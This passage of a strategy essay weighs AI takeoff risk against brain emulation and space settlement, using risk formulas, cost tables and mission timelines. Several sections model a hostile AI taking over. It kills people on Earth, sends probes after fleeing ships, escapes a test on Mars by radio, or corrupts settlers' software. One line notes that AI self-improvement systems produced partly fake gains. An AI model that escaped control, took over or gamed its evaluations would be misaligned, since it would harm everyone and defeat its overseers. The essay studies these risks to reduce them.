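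Past data can't fully separate the effects of labour and computing power, because companies have increased both together. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* therefore proposes randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams. Computing power is a weak bottleneck if teams with a tenth as much of it make nearly as much progress, and a strong one if they get stuck. The post also suggests testing how much of the apparent progress in software comes from better training data, which a fixed group of AI researchers might be unable to keep producing.

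A direct test of compounding would compare three successive generations of AI. Researchers would have each model try to improve its own training method without human help, on the same number of computers, and record how long it took to double the method's efficiency. The later models would be more capable, but they would start from better methods, which are harder to improve. Self-improvement would be compounding if the doublings took 12, 10 and 8 months, and slowing if they took 12, 14 and 17.

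The testers would have to score the results on hidden tasks, since both AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine produced gains that were partly fake. They would also need to include large models and vague problems, or a narrow acceleration could be mistaken for a general one. The test would be expensive and might take years if improvement did not accelerate. If it did, the last rounds would be the quickest, so the testers would need to have decided beforehand when to stop.

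## Whether seed AI or brain emulation comes first, and which order is safer

If forecasts of automated AI research by 2027 or 2028 are even roughly right, a human brain emulation would have to arrive very soon to come before a seed AI, and brain science is nowhere near producing one. But the order isn't completely settled, because governments could hold AI back and AI could speed up brain science.

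### How far brain mapping has come

*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 300 neurons, was the first animal whose wiring researchers mapped completely. The map appeared in 1986 after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons through printed micrographs with coloured pens. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron.

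In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of the entire brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, but people still spent 33 person-years correcting it.

A year later the MICrONS project released a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. According to the Allen Institute, one of the project's partners, the work took seven years, and the sample contains about 4 kilometres of axons, the fibres that carry signals away from neurons. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse was alive, so researchers can compare what a neuron did with how it was wired. But the map is mostly unchecked. By January 2025 people had corrected about 1,700 axons in a sample of some 120,000 neurons.

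Working models are much further behind. The figures in this table come from a report by Zanichelli and colleagues and from *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, who led the report.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | One of the best models so far | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Whole nervous system | 136 neurons, which steer a virtual worm towards food | More than half the neurons, learning, chemical signals that bypass synapses |
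| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | 127,400 neurons, which respond realistically to taste and touch | Spontaneous activity, learning, most chemical signals |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2 per cent of the brain | About 230,000 neurons of visual cortex, most of them highly simplified | The rest of the brain, and most of the real wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, almost all unchecked | 86 billion simplified neurons, at 1/120 of normal speed | The real wiring |

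The human brain model ran on 14,000 graphics chips and simulated about five minutes of brain activity. Its builders, at Fudan University in China, estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show individual neurons. The model is good evidence that computers can simulate 86 billion simple neurons, but almost no evidence about how a real brain's neurons work together.

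### Why a wiring map is not a working brain

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the nervous system of the roundworm C. elegans for 40 years, but they still can't emulate the worm. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, says nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

One reason is that a map shows where neurons connect but not how strongly they affect each other. Philip Shiu and colleagues, who built the 2024 fly model, assumed that every synapse has the same strength. They chose that strength so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would activate a neuron that extends its mouthparts. Of the model's 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91 per cent were correct, which is impressive for such a crude model. But its neurons fire only when stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active.

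Many signals also bypass the wiring. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring map, because neurons release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm model that includes these chemicals.

Recordings of living brains could fill some of the gaps, but very different models can produce the same activity, so finding the right one takes a lot of data. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's brain activity for about 20 seconds. If the group's trend holds, predicting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Microscopes can't see individual neurons more than about 1.5 millimetres deep in a mouse's brain, so nobody can record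 the whole brain. Researchers would have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

Learning is even harder to emulate. An emulation without rules for changing its synapses could behave plausibly for perhaps a few minutes but couldn't form a new memory. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, these rules are the critical uncertainty. To see a synapse in enough detail, researchers have to kill and preserve the tissue, so they can't check how the same synapse has changed a day later.

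### The fruit fly "upload" of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly walking, eating and grooming itself. The company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), claimed in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* to have achieved "91% behavior accuracy" using only the FlyWire map, the number of synapses in each connection, a list of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and a simple neuron model. The 91 per cent appears to come from Shiu's study, which measured the accuracy of predictions about particular circuits and did not include a virtual body.

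Techyes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* criticized Eon for releasing videos without detailed methods, a scientific paper or an independent check. Some of Eon's own advisers were also unhappy. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes one of them, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who had advised the company not to claim an upload unless it had "damn good evidence". Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted Hayworth's comment. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* (2026) called for agreed standards for judging such claims.

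A preprint two weeks later showed why standards are necessary. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the researchers used a neural network based on the worm's wiring to control a virtual fly's body. If a worm's wiring can make a fly's body walk, a walking virtual fly is poor evidence that anyone has emulated a fly's brain. It would be more convincing if silencing the same neurons in a real fly and a virtual one changed both in the same way. Shiu's team ran some tests of this kind for feeding and grooming, but nobody has done so for most of what a fly does.

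### Which is likely to arrive first

Schons thinks a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish could arrive in three to eight years, probably for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he guesses a mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He warns the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. Eon aims to emulate a mouse within two years.

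Schons also expects the first human emulation to be a composite of data from many people, without any particular person's memories or personality. This would remove one of the main safety advantages of emulation, because nobody could choose a kind and careful person to copy.

AI is already making some of the work much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and correcting the tracing by hand another $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER, an AI tool that reduces the correction work about 80-fold. Schons thinks that with PATHFINDER and better microscopy, researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he suggests the low hundreds of millions. *State of Brain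 Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost per neuron falling towards $1 by 2030, but at that price, mapping a human brain would still cost $86 billion.

Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it has sped up tracing, because the process has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the delay if a superintelligence did everything it could to help. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature. Researchers would then have to test the method on mice, and scanning one human brain in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes. The post concludes that the work would take six months if everything went right the first time, but probably more than a year.

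An AI that could run a brain emulation programme could almost certainly do AI research too, and AI research doesn't have to wait for neurons to grow. Faster brain science alone is therefore unlikely to make emulation come first. People would also have to stop developing AI once it was good enough to help with emulation but before it could take off, and hold it at that level for a year or more.

Emulation could also come first if AI progress stalled for decades, for example because good ideas ran out or computing power became scarce. A huge increase in funding might speed up emulation research, since fewer than 500 people now work directly on it. A crude model might also be enough if brains turn out to be simpler than most neuroscientists think. None of these developments looks likely at present.

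### Two transitions instead of one

Developing brain emulation first might not be safer, even if it is possible. As Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence*, humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions, first to emulation and later to the more powerful AI that emulations would probably build.

Let a be the probability of an existential catastrophe if seed AI comes first. Let w be the probability that the emulation transition causes one, and b the probability that AI causes one later, if humanity has survived the emulation transition. The total risk with emulation first is w plus the probability of surviving the first transition but not the second, which is (1 − w)b. Emulation first is therefore safer only if

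w + (1 − w)b < a

Suppose a is 0.20 and w is 0.08. Then b must be less than 0.12 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.13. The emulations would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than a third to make up for the danger of creating them. These values are invented, as are those in the table, which keeps w at 0.08 and varies a.

| Risk if seed AI comes first (a) | Later AI risk must be below (b) | Necessary reduction in AI risk |
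|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 78% |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 35% |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 9% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 1% |

Someone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI should welcome almost anything that might help, including a fairly dangerous emulation project. For someone who accepts Ord's estimate of 10 per cent, emulation would have to remove nearly four-fifths of the risk from AI to be worthwhile. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion without using numbers. He thought that developing emulation first would probably make the AI transition safer, but that it was very unclear whether it would lower the total risk. In his view, that order should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to handle AI.

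The formula compares two orders of events, but nobody can be sure of bringing about the one they prefer. A project that tries to get emulation first may produce neuromorphic AI instead, which Bostrom considered a serious drawback of trying. Suppose b is 0.10, so that emulation first has a total risk of about 0.17, and suppose that a failed project leads to neuromorphic AI with a risk of 0.25. If doing nothing carries a risk of 0.20, the project is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 64 per cent.

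### What emulations would do to the later risk

The main reason to expect b to be lower than a is Salamon's point that fast emulations would have more time to work on AI safety. They might also find a seed AI less overwhelming, since they could think at closer to its speed. But both benefits depend on cheap computers. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that the first emulations would run at no more than about five times human speed and cost about $40,000 an hour. Per hour of work, they would cost at least 40 times as much as the people they copied.

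Emulations might also help researchers understand minds. An experimenter could pause an emulation, examine any neuron and replay the same decision with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a living person. This might reveal how the brain represents human values, and so how to build an AI that shares them. According to the post, this probably wouldn't add much, because language models have already learned a great deal about human values from books, and psychologists can study living people without scanning their brains.

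A world that had already been through one such transition might be better prepared for the next. It would presumably have laws about digital minds and governments less inclined to dismiss warnings about superintelligence. Shulman's superorganisms could make a ban on dangerous AI easier to enforce.

But if emulated researchers sped up safety research and AI development equally, the AI would arrive sooner with no more safety work done. They might speed up development more, because companies pay for better AI and progress in development is easier to measure than progress in safety. Human officials would have less time to respond, and a country whose rival had thousands of emulated engineers might feel that it had to rush. So b would be lower only if someone directed the emulations towards safety work and kept them on it despite competitive pressure.

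### Spare hardware and sudden takeoff

The amount of computing power available when seed AI arrives also affects the risk. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined the common argument that computers as powerful as a brain will soon be cheap and that human-level AI will follow. They asked what would happen if the hardware arrived on time but the software didn't.

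In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about this work, Sandberg (2010) describes two cases. If hardware is the main obstacle, developers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a large enough computer. The AI will need most of that computer, so they won't be able to run many copies, and takeoff will at first be only about as fast as the growth of computing power. If software is the main obstacle, computers will keep getting cheaper while researchers wait for the missing insight. When it comes, developers will have far more computing power than they need (Sandberg calls this a hardware overhang), and takeoff could be very sudden.

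For example, suppose a project can afford to run one human-level AI but doesn't know how to write the software. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the same budget will pay for 32 copies after 10 years and about 1,000 after 20. Sandberg concludes that an early takeoff would probably be gradual and a late one sudden, and that a late, gradual takeoff is hard to argue for coherently.

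The argument is weaker now than it was in 2010, because training a modern AI takes far more computing power than running it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one copy of a leading model needs 8 to 16 H100 chips. A company that had trained a human-level AI of that size on 100,000 of these chips could immediately run at least 6,000 copies on them. Even an early seed AI would therefore have a large overhang, though a later one's would probably be larger.

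The same reasoning is also an argument against developing emulation first. By the post's central estimate, one emulation would need about 20,000 H100s, so 1,000 emulations would need 20 million. If the emulated researchers then designed an AI as efficient as today's models, those chips could run between 1.25 and 2.5 million copies of it. Delaying seed AI until after emulation could give people more time to prepare, but it could also make the takeoff much more sudden.

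### Whether to fund emulation deliberately

In 2010 Sandberg suggested that if a late, sudden AI takeoff seemed likely, people might try to start an emulation-led one earlier by working harder on scanning and neuroscience. He thought it would be relatively good if this research accidentally produced AI, because the AI would arrive while hardware was still scarce. In the Effective Altruism Forum post on partial emulations, the same accident is a reason not to do the research. Sandberg's view made more sense when AI seemed likely to make little progress for decades. Today AI is advancing quickly and companies already own millions of suitable chips, so an accidental boost to AI would do little to reduce the hardware overhang and would leave less time for safety work.

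Other supporters want emulation so people can keep up with AI. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay critical of Eon's claim, quotes the company's aim: "Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence". Schons began his work hoping emulation could give AI human values, but he is now less certain because AI has advanced so fast. He still sees good scientific reasons for it, such as testing psychiatric treatments on a model before people. A $100 million project to emulate a fly or fish would also show how much detail an emulation needs, which would improve later forecasts.

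*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that such spending would do almost nothing to reduce the risk from AI. It estimates that $100 million spent before human-level AI exists would make emulation available only about 0.3 months sooner afterwards, because AI would quickly redo most of the earlier work. That would matter only if the world had banned further AI development and the ban happened to collapse within those 0.3 months. If emulation takes 12 months and the ban has about a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month, the probability of this is

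0.3 ÷ (12e) ≈ 0.9 per cent

where e is about 2.718. This is the most favourable case, and the post uses 0.3 per cent as a more realistic figure. It then assumes a 1 per cent chance that the world agrees on such a ban and that emulation is useful, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in existential risk if emulation arrives in time. Multiplying the three gives a total reduction of about three in a million for $100 million.

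The 1 per cent is a guess, and at 10 per cent the benefit would be ten times as large. The post also assumes that AI would make most of the earlier research obsolete. If the ban stopped AI before then, early work on emulation would save more time. But a benefit of three in a million is so small that even a modest increase in the chance of dangerous neuromorphic AI would outweigh it.

A funder could try to pay only for the safer parts of brain emulation research, such as scanning methods and maps of animal brains, which probably give AI companies little that they can use. This wouldn't bring a working emulation much closer, because what emulation most needs is an understanding of how the brain learns. Discoveries about learning could also be very valuable to AI companies, so funding that work might bring neuromorphic AI first. It would be safer to study learning during an enforced halt to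 AI development, when companies couldn't use the results straight away, but inspectors would then have to watch neuroscience laboratories as well as data centres.

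## How the timing of crewed missions relative to seed AI matters

A refuge from a hostile AI has to be ready before the AI exists, but almost all the announced dates for sending people into space are for missions that depend on supplies from Earth. Building a self-sufficient settlement would take much longer than making a first landing.

### Planned missions to the Moon and Mars

The American and Chinese governments are trying to land people on the Moon by the end of the decade. NASA plans to send four astronauts into Earth orbit in 2027 on Artemis III, a 14-day flight to practise docking with test versions of two lunar landers, SpaceX's Starship and Blue Origin's Blue Moon (NASA, 2026). Artemis IV would land astronauts near the Moon's south pole in 2028. According to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, NASA will wait as long as possible before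 choosing between the landers, and wants a base for long stays in the 2030s. These dates could easily slip. Sauers (2026), in *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*, reports that Artemis III was already about three months behind in September, and that NASA's administrator called a launch in summer 2027 the "best-case scenario".

China hopes to land two people on the moon before 2030. Global Times' *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030* (2026) describes a plan in which one Long March 10 rocket puts a lander into lunar orbit and another launches three astronauts to meet it. One astronaut would stay in orbit while the other two land. City News Service's *China plans 2-astronaut lunar landing before 2030* (2026) notes that the date is only a target and that the lander has to make an uncrewed flight first.

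Starship matters most for settlement because SpaceX designed it to carry heavy loads and be reused many times. It first reached orbit in September 2026, on its 14th test flight, which CBS News' *SpaceX launches Starship on giant rocket's first flight to orbit* (2026) calls a major milestone. On the next flight, in November, the booster exploded over the Gulf of Mexico, but the ship completed 14 orbits and the launch tower caught it in its mechanical arms when it returned. The Insider's *SpaceX впервые вернула Starship с орбиты на стартовую башню* (2026) notes that SpaceX has yet to show it can refuel a Starship in orbit, which the lunar version needs before leaving for the Moon.

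In January 2025, Musk wanted to skip the Moon, which he called "a distraction", and hoped to send an uncrewed ship to Mars by the end of 2026, according to FOX 5 New York's *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon*. In February 2026 he announced that SpaceX would build a "self-growing city" on the Moon first. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026) quotes his reason, that the Moon city might take less than ten years, "whereas Mars would take 20+ years". Reuters adds that he still plans to start on a Mars city within five to seven years.

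According to TechBriefly (2026), he has also said that people might fly to Mars in 2031, and he claimed in 2017 that a Mars base would be ready for settlers as early as 2024. In July he hoped to take as many as tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years. Folk (2026), in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*, reports that he admitted this figure was rather outrageous, given that only a dozen or so people have ever been to the Moon.

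Putting the Moon first makes sense for SpaceX, since ships can leave for the Moon much more often than for Mars and arrive within days. But this easy access also makes the Moon a worse refuge than Mars from a hostile AI. A radio signal from Earth reaches the Moon in 1.3 seconds, and an AI with rockets could get there within a week.

### How many people self-sufficiency takes

Estimates of the number of people a self-sufficient settlement would need differ by a factor of about 9,000. In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020), Jean-Marc Salotti calculated a minimum of 110 for Mars. His basic condition, as IFLScience explains, is that keeping everyone alive must take less working time than the settlers have. Some work, such as growing food, increases with the number of people, but one power plant or workshop can serve many people.

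In a simplified version of the model, each settler can work c hours a year, and a of those hours go on that settler's own needs. If the shared work takes B hours a year in total, the number of settlers must be at least

B ÷ (c − a)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 2,000, a is 1,000 and B is 500,000. The settlement then needs at least 500 people. If making their own computer chips and medicines raised the shared work, B, to a billion hours, the settlers would need to number at least a million.

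Salotti's figure of 110 settlers depends on assumptions about engineering and on the settlers being well organized, and he says only that survival might be easier than expected if the number is confirmed. A group of exactly 110 would have no spare working hours, so if an accident killed ten of them, the rest could no longer keep up with the work.

Musk usually talks about a million people, and he now has a financial interest in that number. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX has granted him a billion shares that he will receive only if the company reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people. The Moon probably could not sustain a city of that size for long. Clubic's *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles* cites a September 2026 study that found a million people would use up the Moon's known water in 2.4 years, or in about a century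 if they recycled it as thoroughly as the International Space Station does.

Robots could reduce the number of settlers needed by doing much of the shared work, and Musk expects them to help build the factories in his lunar city. A few hundred settlers might then be enough. But the robots would need capable AI, so the quickest way to make a settlement independent of Earth may be to have it rely on AI.

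### The dates beside the AI forecasts

In his 2017 paper, Musk estimated that building a self-sustaining city of a million people on Mars would take 40 to 100 years from the first ship's departure. The last row of the table counts those years from 2031.

| Event | Date | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than any human AI researcher | 2027 | AI Futures Project, as a forecast |
| Artemis III docking tests in Earth orbit | 2027 | NASA |
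| Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI, as a target |
| American Moon landing | 2028 | NASA |
| Chinese Moon landing | Before 2030 | China's space programme |
| First people leave for Mars | Perhaps 2031 | Musk |
| Moon base for long stays | 2030s | NASA |
| "Self-growing city" on the Moon | Before 2036 | Musk |
| City on Mars | After 2046 | Musk |
| Self-sufficient city of a million on Mars | About 2071 to 2131 | Musk's 2017 estimate |

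An automated AI researcher is not a superintelligence, and its progress might level off. The AI forecasts could also be badly wrong, as the Singularity Institute's were. But even if takeoff came in 2057, 30 years after the AI Futures Project's date, it would still come before the earliest date for a self-sufficient Mars settlement of a million people. Musk's dates have also tended to slip. At 100 passengers a ship, his 2017 assumption, moving a million people would take 10,000 flights, not counting cargo. Ships can leave for Mars efficiently only about every 26 months, so SpaceX would have to launch more than 500 passenger ships at every opportunity for 40 years.

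If Salotti is roughly right, a settlement of a few hundred people could be ready much sooner than a city. The settlers would still have to show that they could replace everything that wore out, including the machines that made the replacements. They couldn't be sure of this while supply ships kept arriving.

### Garrett on AI and the silence of the galaxy

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that AI advances faster than space settlement for reasons that would apply to any civilisation. AI development depends mostly on data and processing power, while space travel needs a great deal of energy, suitable materials, and ways to keep bodies alive in harsh places. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, but a self-sustaining civilisation on several planets may take many decades, possibly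 centuries.

He uses this gap to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. A great filter is a barrier that almost no civilisation gets past, and Garrett suggests AI may be one. His calculation relies on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy whose radio signals we might detect:

N = (rate at which stars form) × (fraction with planets) × (suitable planets for each) × (fraction where life begins) × (fraction of those where intelligence evolves) × (fraction of those that develop advanced technology) × L

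L is the average number of years for which a civilisation goes on sending signals. Garrett takes the product of the first three terms, which astronomers know fairly well, to be about 0.1 a year. Nobody knows the next three, but he uses an optimistic value of 0.1 for their product, so

N ≈ 0.01 × L

If AI ends most civilisations before they can settle other planets, he expects L to be 100 to 200 years. That gives one or two civilisations in the galaxy at any time, and our telescopes would probably miss them.

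The silence is weak evidence for this theory because it has many other possible explanations. Garrett mentions that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below 0.1 for the three unknown terms. If their product were one in a million, N would be only 0.1 even if civilisations lasted a million years each. The galaxy would then be silent because intelligent life hardly ever appears, and we could learn nothing about AI from the silence.

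The filter would also have to stop nearly every civilisation. If 99 per cent last 150 years and the remaining 1 per cent last ten million, the average is about 100,000 years and N is about 1,000. A few careful or lucky civilisations would be enough to fill the galaxy with signals, so the theory works only if AI is almost impossible to survive, not just very dangerous.

Another difficulty is that the AI might outlive its makers. Garrett says that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. An AI that had killed its makers to get resources should therefore be at least as easy to detect as they were. He avoids this problem by supposing that the disasters destroy the machines too. That might well happen in a nuclear war that military AI started by accident, but it seems much less likely after a takeover by a superintelligence that needs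 nobody's help.

Even if AI doesn't explain the silence, Garrett may be right that humanity is further along with AI than with settling other planets. He sees settlement as protection because if one planet falls, people on the others may survive and learn from its mistakes. This reasoning applies better to accidents than to a hostile AI that could spread through the galaxy. He also suggests that people could test advanced AI on one planet without endangering everyone, but an AI under test on Mars could send a copy of itself to Earth by radio unless people cut off all contact between the two planets.

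Garrett compares the two timelines only qualitatively. His equation estimates the number of civilisations and does not give the probability that humanity will have a settlement ready before AI takeoff.

### A settlement or only supplied crews before seed AI

If a self-sufficient settlement comes before a hostile seed AI, some people might survive an attack that stopped at Earth. Their chances would depend heavily on how long the settlement had been self-sufficient. A settlement that had gone a century without supplies would have replaced its power plants and trained several generations of doctors, while one that had become self-sufficient only the year before would be at its most fragile when it lost any chance of help.

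An early settlement would also give humanity a second chance only if the settlers behaved differently from people on Earth. They would need the same technologies, and they might be quicker to automate because labour would be so scarce. If they built a seed AI before Earth did, the catastrophe would begin in the settlement that was meant to protect people from it.

At present it seems much more likely that the only people in space when a seed AI arrives will be crews who depend on supplies from Earth. Suppose a lunar base has 12 people and 20 tonnes of packaged food. At 1.8 kilograms per person per day, the food lasts about two and a half years. If the AI is safe, the crew goes home. If it has killed everyone on Earth, the crew can return to a planet that the AI controls or stay until the food runs out, and a dozen people would be unlikely to rebuild humanity from either place.

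Such a crew might matter in one case. A less capable AI might release a deadly virus and then break down, leaving Earth habitable but dangerous to visit for a year or two. A larger base that could wait that long and had ships for the journey back might save the species without becoming self-sufficient. It would also need enough people of the right ages to have children, which planners of short missions don't consider when choosing a crew.

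Otherwise, the missions planned for the next few years would do little to change the outcome of an AI catastrophe. They could still bring a settlement closer by teaching engineers how to build one. But a landing in 2028 instead of 2030 would matter only if it led to a settlement two years earlier and the AI arrived in those two years.

### A safe seed AI first

A safe superintelligence could make space travel much cheaper and less dangerous. It might design better reactors and life support, and send robots to build and test a town before anyone moved in. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) use the term Founder for a probe that could prepare a habitat for people at another star. It would build with local materials and might first change conditions on a whole planet. They distinguish it from simpler Explorer probes, which carry out a predefined mission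 and would cope badly with surroundings unlike those in their training data.

If a safe AI is coming soon, starting a settlement now saves little time. Suppose a settlement would take 40 years at today's pace, but a safe AI will arrive in 15 years and make the remaining work go ten times as fast. People who start now will have 25 years of work left when the AI arrives and will finish it in two and a half, or 17½ years from today. People who wait for the AI will finish 19 years from today, so 15 years of early work brings the settlement forward by only 18 months. The true speed-up would probably be smaller for anything that involves flying to Mars and back, because an AI can't change the orbits that limit when ships can launch.

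The settlement would also matter less as insurance. An AI that could build a town on Mars could presumably help deflect asteroids and stop pandemics on Earth. The settlement would remain useful if somebody else might still build a hostile AI, although a safe AI with a decisive strategic advantage could probably prevent that. People who wanted to go for other reasons could leave once the journey was no more dangerous than a long flight.

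### A hostile AI and the ships that left early

If a hostile AI took over while a crew was on its way to Mars, the crew would, at a minimum, be cut off from Earth. Even if the AI ignored them, their survival would depend on what was already on Mars when they landed.

It might seem safer to leave the solar system early and get a long way ahead. Imagine a ship that travels at 5 per cent of the speed of light and has a 50-year lead when a hostile AI sends a probe after it at 50 per cent. (The ship would be more than a thousand times as fast as Apollo 10, which holds the record for a crewed flight.) After 50 years the ship is 2.5 light-years away. The probe gains 0.45 light-years on it every year and catches it in

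2.5 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 5.6 years

By then the ship has covered about 2.8 of the 4.2 light-years to the nearest star. Each further year of lead adds only about 40 days to the chase. The settlers would need a lead of about 76 years to reach that star before the probe, and 1,800 years to reach one 100 light-years away. Even if they arrived first, they would have to stop there, and the probe could follow them.

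Nobody knows how to build a probe this fast, but researchers have seriously tried to work out what it would take. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated that a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach at between 50 and 99 per cent of the speed of light. It would dismantle Mercury to make solar collectors around the Sun, which they thought might take a few decades, and would then need about six hours of the Sun's output for the launches. They assumed that a machine able to copy itself might weigh only 30 grams. Hein and Baxter are much less optimistic about size, and expect that a spacecraft with as much computing power as a human brain would still weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes in 2050 to 2060.

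The table shows the least energy each craft would need to reach its speed, compared with the roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity the world generates in a year. Real launchers would use much more because they waste energy.

| Craft | Mass at launch | Speed (share of light speed) | World electricity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers' ship (invented mass) | 10,000 tonnes | 5% | 10 years |
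| 30-gram probe that does not stop | 30 grams | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 30-gram probe with fuel to stop | 7.3 kilograms | 50% | 8 hours |
| Probe with a brain's computing power | 100 tonnes | 50% | 12 years |

The fuel figure in the third row is for a rocket whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light. Stopping such a rocket from half the speed of light requires a launch mass about 243 times the final mass. A probe sent only to destroy the ship would not have to stop. At half the speed of light, 30 grams would hit the ship with about five times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

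The chase would be harder than the arithmetic suggests, because the probe would have to find a small target across light-years of space, and the ship could switch off its engines or change course. The AI would also have to build the launcher first, although a ten-year delay would lengthen the chase by only about 13 months. If Hein and Baxter are right about the size of a capable probe, an AI might not think catching one ship was worth 12 years of the world's electricity. But that would be a trivial amount of energy for an AI that was already surrounding the Sun with collectors.

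### Crews that need autonomous AI

The farther people go from Earth, the more they will depend on AI. A crew near Mars that asked mission control what to do about a fire might wait 45 minutes for the reply. Hein and Baxter describe uses for AI on crewed ships, such as planning the day's work, managing the power supply, and diagnosing and repairing faults. At another star, where an answer would take years, software would have to handle almost anything the crew couldn't.

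This need not mean taking a seed AI along. A program that diagnoses broken pumps doesn't have to be able to redesign itself, and settlers could test it on Earth and refuse later updates. An old, well-understood program would be harder for a hostile AI to corrupt from a distance. However, it would fall further behind newer programs, and the settlers would be tempted to accept one from Earth after the first death it might have prevented.

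A settlement that relied on capable AI would be a poor refuge from it. A few hundred people busy growing food could not study their software as thoroughly as a large laboratory could, or switch off the system that made their oxygen while they looked for a fault. They would be safest with separate, simple controls for air and power, but these would require more human work and therefore a larger minimum population.

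### What the insurance is worth

A rough estimate of what a settlement is worth as protection from AI takes three probabilities. Let p be the probability of a hostile takeoff that kills everyone on Earth, q the probability that a self-sufficient settlement is ready in time, and s the probability that it then survives. The settlement lowers the risk of extinction by

p × q × s

If p is 0.10, q is 0.02 and s is 0.05, the reduction is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. s could be 0.05 if one hostile AI in ten left Mars alone and the settlement had an even chance of lasting without Earth. All three numbers are guesses, but a simple model shows where q might come from. Suppose takeoff has the same chance of happening each year until it occurs, with an average wait of M years, and the settlement takes T years to build. The probability that the settlement is ready first is then e^(−T/M).

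| Years to build the settlement | Average wait of 10 years | Average wait of 30 years | Average wait of 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 51% | 82% |
| 40 | 2% | 26% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 4% | 37% |

Someone who expects takeoff soon therefore has little reason to build a settlement as insurance, because it will almost certainly be finished too late. The benefit is much larger if the expected wait is long. With an average wait of 100 years and a settlement in 40, the reduction in risk is about 1 in 300, provided p is still 0.10. In this model, a rule that delayed AI by ten years would raise q by exactly as much as finishing the settlement ten years early. The delay would also give people ten more years to lower p.

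Lowering p directly looks like a better use of effort. With the original numbers, safety research that reduced p from 0.10 to 0.0999 would do as much good as the settlement. The comparison leaves out asteroids and other disasters confined to Earth, for which q and s would be higher. A supporter of settlement could reasonably base the argument on those disasters.

The insurance is worthless if the settlement raises the chance of a hostile takeoff by too much. Suppose a settlement that is ready in time adds d to p, perhaps because its people build their own AI. The risk of extinction changes from p to (p + d)(1 − s), so the settlement helps only if d is less than about p × s, which here is 0.005, or half a percentage point. But the effort to build a settlement might raise the risk from AI even if the settlement is never finished. The project would then always add the extra risk but bring the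 benefit only 2 per cent of the time. The most it could add to p without doing net harm is p × q × s, which is 0.01 of a percentage point.

### A rocket company that builds AI

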